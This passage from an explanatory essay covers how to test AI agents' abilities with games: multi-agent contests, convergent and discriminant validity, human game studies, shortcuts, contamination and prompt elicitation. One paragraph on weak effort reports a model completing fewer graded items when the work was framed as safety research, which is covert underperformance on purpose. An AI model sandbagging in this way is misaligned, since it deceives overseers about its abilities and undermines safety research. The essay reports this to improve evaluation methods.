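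They also estimated each entry's *base chance*, which takes the place of an ability when a scenario doesn't demand it. Higher-scoring entries had higher base chances, so they did best where cooperation wasn't needed. Some low-scoring entries had stronger cooperative abilities, especially reciprocity, following conventions and dealing with newcomers. The paper suggests that leading teams may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios that didn't reward cooperation, but it also says they may just have been more competent in general.

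The layout's formula affects how to read "stronger". It multiplies seven numbers, one for each demand, using the ability if the demand is present and the base chance if it is absent. One high-scoring entry from Team 1 has a base chance of 0.84, a reciprocity of 0.42 and a convention-following ability of 0.57. A low-scoring entry from Team 10 has 0.76, 0.65 and 0.73. If both entries' scores are on the same scale from 0 to 1, the formula predicts these averages:

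| Demands present | Team 1 | Team 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Reciprocity | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Following conventions | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Both | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Team 10's higher reciprocity means its score falls by a smaller fraction when scenarios require reciprocity. It scores higher in those scenarios only when they include a second demand. A small fall may not be a sign of cooperation, because an agent that plays badly in every scenario has less score to lose.

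The analysis also did not account for which substrate each scenario used. An entry that knew a map well would benefit in every scenario on that map, whatever its co-players did. Comparing its results across different co-players on the same map would come closer to isolating its social abilities. The researchers also left entries out of their comparison of profiles if the layouts predicted their results poorly (an R² of 0.25 or less, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than predicting the average score).

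### Concordia

The Concordia contest applied the same design to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* describes five social situations in text: haggling over fruit, choosing a pub with friends, organising a strike, forming an alliance between villages, and appearing on a reality show. In some scenarios the tested agent was a *visitor* among a majority of other players and had to fit in with their customs. In others, copies of it formed the majority, called *residents*, and had to keep cooperating with each other when a few outsiders joined.

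All 25 teams had to use the same language model, Gemma 2 9B, and could change only the software around it, so differences between entries came from that software. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible result) to 1 (the highest). Only five entries did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent.

The organisers labelled each scenario's demands before the contest began, so the results couldn't influence the labels. Scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. In the ability profiles, the best entries differed most from the baseline in persuasion, and the weakest entries were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. None of these labels refers to opponent modelling. Persuasion may require it, but an agent could also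 persuade people with arguments that work on almost anyone.

The agents' ranking changed with their co-players. In the main evaluation, the agent in2ai_megamind came first and taehun_cgcal came fourth. When the six finalists played each other, taehun_cgcal won and in2ai_megamind came last, below the baseline. The final used a small set of opponents, but such a large reversal is a reason to report results separately for each group of co-players.

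For some agents, the measurement layout and the other prediction methods all predicted new results less accurately than the agent's average score did. The paper shows profiles only for agents with an R² of at least 0.35. The labels may have omitted something that affected the remaining agents' results, or those agents may have behaved too erratically to predict, since Gemma sometimes produced text unrelated to the task. Several teams also reported much higher scores in the development phase, which suggests they had fitted their agents to the practice scenarios.

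## Checking that a test measures the ability it names

An agent that does well at Decrypto may be good at modelling other players or only at word association. One test can't show which, but comparing several can help. The standard method comes from psychology. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed measuring several abilities, each in several ways, and checking which scores rise and fall together.

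### Agreement and distinctness

If a card game and a maze both measure working memory, agents that do well in one should tend to do well in the other. Psychologists call this *convergent validity*. Scores on a memory test should also correlate more strongly with scores on other memory tests than with scores on tests of other abilities, which is called *discriminant validity*. Campbell and Fiske stressed the second check because researchers often skipped it. A new ability is supposed to differ from those already known, so too high a correlation with tests of known abilities can be evidence against a test of the new one.

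Suppose forty agents take tests of memory and opponent modelling, each in a card game and in a maze. These are invented correlations between their scores:

| | Memory, cards | Memory, maze | Opponents, cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, maze | 0.60 | | |
| Opponents, cards | 0.80 | 0.62 | |
| Opponents, maze | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The tests pass the agreement check, with the two memory tests correlating at 0.60 and the two opponent-modelling tests at 0.55. These correlations alone don't establish that each test measures the ability it names.

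The tests fail the distinctness check. Memory in the card game correlates almost as strongly with opponent modelling in the maze (0.58), a different ability in a different game, as with memory in the maze (0.60). It correlates most strongly with opponent modelling in the card game (0.80). The likely explanation is that some agents are better at everything, which raises all six correlations, and that each game has demands of its own, such as reading the cards. If the four correlations between different abilities were about 0.2, the tests would pass both checks.

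With forty agents, a correlation of 0.60 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.35 to 0.77, so small differences between correlations in such a table mean little. The games also need to differ substantially. Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one scale, with the same test given twice at the reliability end and two completely different tests of the same ability at the validity end. Agreement between two card games with the same display is close to the reliability end.

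A classic example of failure is a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike studied in 1936. Three of its parts correlated at 0.28 on average with each other, but at 0.33 with parts of a general mental test that used different kinds of question. The social questions therefore gave no evidence of a separate social ability. Games that testers rate for "social reasoning" may also fail to measure a separate ability.

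Campbell and Fiske then rearranged the same correlations to check whether the tests measured comprehension, vocabulary and memory, treating social and abstract content as two ways of testing each. Comprehension and vocabulary now looked somewhat distinct, but memory didn't. Whether something counts as an ability or as part of the method depends on the tester's purpose. KidGym, for example, scores instruction-following as an ability, but someone testing memory would want to keep instruction-following from affecting the score.

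### Why AI agents make distinctness hard to show

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies these checks to 56 AI benchmarks. It measures how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the models, then compares pairs meant to measure the same concept with pairs meant to measure different concepts.

The main obstacle is that strong models tend to be strong at nearly everything. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, each of the ten benchmarks had a correlation, or loading, above 0.76 with the single general factor. Two tests that share only this factor correlate at the product of their loadings, so any two of these benchmarks would correlate at 0.58 or more, whatever abilities they were meant to measure. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found an even stronger pattern in 19 models, with one component accounting for 90% of the variation across five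 benchmarks.

Some researchers set a stricter standard than Campbell and Fiske did. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) requires reasoning scores to be uncorrelated with distinct abilities such as social intelligence, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes valid tests as correlating only with tests of similar things. Few tests of language models or people could meet that standard. A more realistic requirement is that tests of different abilities correlate clearly less than tests of the same ability.

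A tester can remove much of the general factor by using control tasks. Instead of correlating raw scores, the tester can measure how far each agent's score falls when a game hides information, then check whether agents with a large fall in the card game also have a large fall in the maze. The disadvantage is noise. If the hidden and visible versions each have reliability r and correlate with each other at c, and their scores vary equally, the reliability of the difference is

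(r − c) / (1 − c)

With r = 0.90 and c = 0.80, the reliability of the difference is only 0.50, so half the variation in how far agents' scores fall would be noise. Running enough episodes to raise r to 0.98 would raise that reliability to 0.90.

### Predicting results on unseen tasks

Correlations among existing tests don't show whether the ability affects performance outside those tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that benchmarks which pass both checks should help predict whether a model can do new, related tasks. The third check tests this directly. The tester estimates each agent's memory, picks a new game that requires memory, and writes down how well each agent should do before any of them plays.

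The memory estimate has to predict results better than the agent's overall average score, which will already predict many of them fairly well. The improvement should be larger in games that demand memory than in games that don't. If the estimate improves predictions equally in all games, it is probably another measure of how well the agent plays in general.

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open language models text versions of 13 psychological tasks, which they had sorted into cognitive groups beforehand. These groups had no reliable predictive advantage over random groups of the same size. Random groups are a good baseline because averaging several tasks reduces noise whether or not the tasks have anything in common. An average of several game scores may therefore predict well without measuring the ability it is named after, although this evidence comes only from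 text tasks and open models.

### How games fare in people

With human players, researchers can compare games with established ability tests. In *Selling points*, Baniqued, Lee and colleagues (2013) had 209 people play 20 casual web games and take a battery of cognitive tests. In one game, Sushi Go Round, the player learns recipes, orders ingredients and clears tables for new customers.

*Cognitive training with casual video games* (Baniqued, Kranz and colleagues, 2014) reports how scores on four games that seemed to require working memory and reasoning correlated with scores on tests of those abilities. The correlations were 0.5 to 0.6 when scores were combined across games and across tests, and 0.3 to 0.5 between individual games and tests. For comparison games that seemed to need little of either ability, the highest correlations were around 0.25.

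The four games passed the agreement check, but they correlated about equally with working memory and reasoning, so they hardly distinguished the two. Baniqued and colleagues found this unsurprising because the games combine many demands and the two abilities are related in people.

The 2014 study also trained people on games of this kind for 15 hours. Their game scores improved, but their scores on reasoning and working memory tests did not. A score that rises with practice is therefore weak evidence that the underlying ability has improved.

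Practice can also change what a game measures. Kranz, Baniqued and colleagues (*Examining the Roles of Reasoning and Working Memory*, 2017) analysed about 90 of the trained players. Half had played puzzle games that continued from the last level reached, and the other half fast games that restarted at the first level. The table shows how game scores in the first and tenth sessions correlated with scores on ability tests taken before training.

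| Games | Session | Reasoning | Working memory | Perceptual speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle games | First | 0.58 | 0.42 | −0.05 |
| Puzzle games | Tenth | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| Fast games | First | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Fast games | Tenth | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The puzzle games became better measures of reasoning and working memory compared with the fast games, probably because each new level posed a new problem. But even in the tenth session, reasoning alone explained 51% of the variation, and adding working memory raised that only to 55%. A tester who compares agents should give them equal practice, or the same game may measure different things in different agents.

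Games do better as measures of general intelligence. Quiroga, Escorial and colleagues (2015), in *Can we reliably measure the general factor of intelligence (g)*, gave 188 students twelve commercial games and eleven intelligence tests. The general factor in the games correlated at 0.93 with the general factor in the tests. This is a *latent* correlation, which relates what the games have in common to what the tests have in common. It excludes measurement error and anything specific to one game, so it is much higher than the correlation for a typical game on its own.

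Most of those games were "brain games" that resembled intelligence tests. Quiroga, Diaz and colleagues therefore tested 134 students on ten games from other genres, including shooters and sports games (*Intelligence and video games*, 2019). The latent correlation between game performance and intelligence was still 0.79.

But the names of specific abilities were less reliable. SkyJump and Unpossible are simple games that require fast reactions, so the researchers expected them to correlate with two tests of processing speed. They correlated with neither, and only weakly with tests of reasoning. If, as the researchers suggest, the games require quick decisions or movements while the tests measure how fast people process information, then "speed" refers to at least two abilities.

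Across the wider literature, game scores are less closely related to scores on traditional cognitive tests. *The Relationship Between Game-Related Assessment and Traditional Measures of Cognitive Ability* (2024) combined 52 samples totaling over 6,100 adults and found an average correlation of 0.30, or 0.45 after statistical correction. The correlation was no higher for games intended to measure cognitive ability than for other games. It was higher in studies that used several ability tests, which is another reason to be cautious about a profile based on one game per ability.

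Even a change of format can affect what a test measures. The meta-analysis cites a 1993 comparison by Mead and Drasgow in which paper and computer versions of ability tests correlated at 0.91 for tests with little time pressure, but at 0.72 for speed tests.

Researchers can't assume that these correlations hold for AI agents, which may solve by search a puzzle that people have to reason about.

### What misleads with AI agents, and how to correct for it

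A shortcut can pass the agreement check if it works in several games. The simulated agents that imitated object permanence did well in nearly every kind of task. The Melting Pot winner had hand-written rules for particular maps, which were not evidence of a general ability to cooperate. Before testing any agent, the tester should list the simplest rules that might work, write each as a short program and run it on the test. If a program that remembers nothing scores 60% on a memory test, an agent's score of 65% is only weak evidence of memory.

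Familiar games are a particular problem when testing language models, because the models' training data include rulebooks, strategy guides and records of play. Momentè and colleagues argue that games are less affected by this problem than question-and-answer tests, because a training set can't contain every possible exchange between players. Their argument holds for whole games, but a model can still recall openings, standard tactics or the solution to a famous puzzle. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend private test sets for this reason.

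Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, used new games instead. OpenAI's o1 wrote rules and code for 1,000 two-player games for $1,162. The researchers removed games with faults, then trained opponents for the rest by having programs play against themselves. They kept a game only if one trained program could beat the chosen opponent more than 80% of the time, so that a language model couldn't lose just because its opponent was unbeatable. This left 126 games. The reasoning models of the time won 31% to 36% of their matches, and the other models won 7% to 9%.

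A game with new rules can still call for familiar strategies. For example, one of the generated games is a spell-casting duel that works like rock-paper-scissors. The researchers compared the games' code only with each other, not with the models' training data. o1 also wrote the games and had the highest win rate, though its lead was within the margin of error. A tester can measure the effect of familiarity more directly by giving agents a well-known game and a disguised version with the same structure. Testing people who know neither version can show whether the disguise itself made the game harder.

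An agent that misreads the instructions can seem to lack an ability, as when language models played 1-back in a 2-back test. Momentè and colleagues tried to avoid this by using only models that scored above 70% on an instruction-following test. Verma and colleagues gave models the rules and a list of legal moves, and counted losses from invalid moves separately. These precautions catch models that can't produce a usable answer, but a model can make legal moves while pursuing the wrong goal. A better check is an easy practice question that the agent can answer only if it understands the rule. In 2-back, for example, the tester could show it three letters and ask for the one two places before the last one.

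A low score can also mean that the agent didn't use its full ability. zxsimon describes a benchmark score as the product of a model's ability and how well the test elicits it. An agent with an ability of 0.8 that shows half of it would score 0.4, the same as an agent with an ability of 0.4 that shows all of it. Momentè and colleagues, for example, had models answer without step-by-step reasoning, which may have understated some abilities more than others.

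Control tasks help correct for weak effort if it lowers scores on every version by the same proportion. In the hidden-reward example, an agent that tried on only half its episodes and failed the rest would score 0.30 with the reward hidden and 0.475 with it visible. Dividing the first score by the second would still give 0.63, as at full effort. But this correction fails if an agent holds back only on certain kinds of work. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of graded items when the instructions framed the work as safety research, and about 16% when they framed matched work as capabilities research.

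zxsimon recommends testing over many prompts and reporting the range of results. The tester shouldn't simply report the best one. If twenty prompts are equally good, and an agent succeeds half the time with each, the best of them will score about 59% over 100 episodes by luck alone. The tester should choose the prompt on one set of instances and measure the score on another. Even then, the result shows only what the agent did under the best conditions anyone tried, and it may be able to do more.

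### Testing a model or a whole system

A harness can supply the ability a test is meant to measure. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a test of memory for historical events, which measures the ability to search if the system can use the internet. They suggest giving people in the comparison group the same tools. That makes the comparison fairer, but the test still doesn't measure memory.

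They nevertheless recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may not be separable. Testing the model alone would also be a poor way to predict how the system will behave in use. They compare AI systems to the human brain, which also has connected parts with different functions.

Burnell and colleagues accept the awkward consequence that the intelligence a tester attributes to a model will depend on the harness around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

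The better approach depends on the decision the test is for. A company choosing a system to deploy needs to know what the whole system can do. A developer deciding whether to improve the model's memory or its notepad needs to test them separately, where possible. Even with a closed product, the tester can switch optional tools on and off. A claim such as "this model has a good memory" is incomplete if the score came from a system with a notepad, so the tester should name the harness and its tools in the claim.

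### The dispute over human categories

DeepMind's framework takes its ten faculties from research on people, but defines them by what a system accomplishes, not how. For example, it leaves out the distinction between short-term and long-term memory, because that distinction reflects mechanisms in the human brain, and focuses on how much a system can keep track of, for how long and how accurately. On this view, it doesn't matter that a language model looks back through a transcript where a person would hold the information in mind.

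The most serious objection is that machine abilities may divide differently from human ones. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* cites studies suggesting that language models can be very good at reasoning but very poor at working memory. The two should go together in the theory of human abilities that the paper uses. Hou and colleagues found that cognitive groups predict no better than random ones, which is more direct evidence that the human categories may not suit models.

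The same test can also work differently in people and machines. zxsimon suggested using betting games to measure a model's confidence, because its bets might reveal more than the confidence it states. But Hou and colleagues found that most models always chose the same wager, including models that classified items accurately. In the n-back task, models had more trouble with lures than with other letters, as people do, but they made far more false alarms on ordinary letters than people did.

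These examples illustrate the difference between performance, which is what a system does on a test, and competence, which is what it is able to do. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that researchers should consider this difference when they compare people with machines, because superficial constraints can hide a machine's competence. Some models, for example, failed the n-back task although their internal activity contained the information they needed. An agent can also succeed on a test by using a shortcut, without having the ability in question. Momentè and colleagues want new experiments designed for language models, as well as studies of what happens inside the models.

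Burnell and colleagues concede much of this. They call their taxonomy a starting point, say that some parts of human cognition may not apply to AI, and note that AI systems already have abilities that people lack. They also say that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance.

Defining faculties by results answers the objection that machines work differently inside, but it doesn't show that the tasks grouped under "memory" draw on the same ability in a machine. If they don't, the system's memory score still fairly summarizes how it compares with people on those tasks, but it won't reliably predict performance on another memory task or help a developer identify what to repair.

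Researchers can test this by comparing how well different groupings predict new models' results in new games. One grouping could follow the human faculties, another could follow task demands such as the number of items and the length of the delay, and a third could come from patterns in models' results. New models are needed because a grouping fitted to one set of models may describe only those models.
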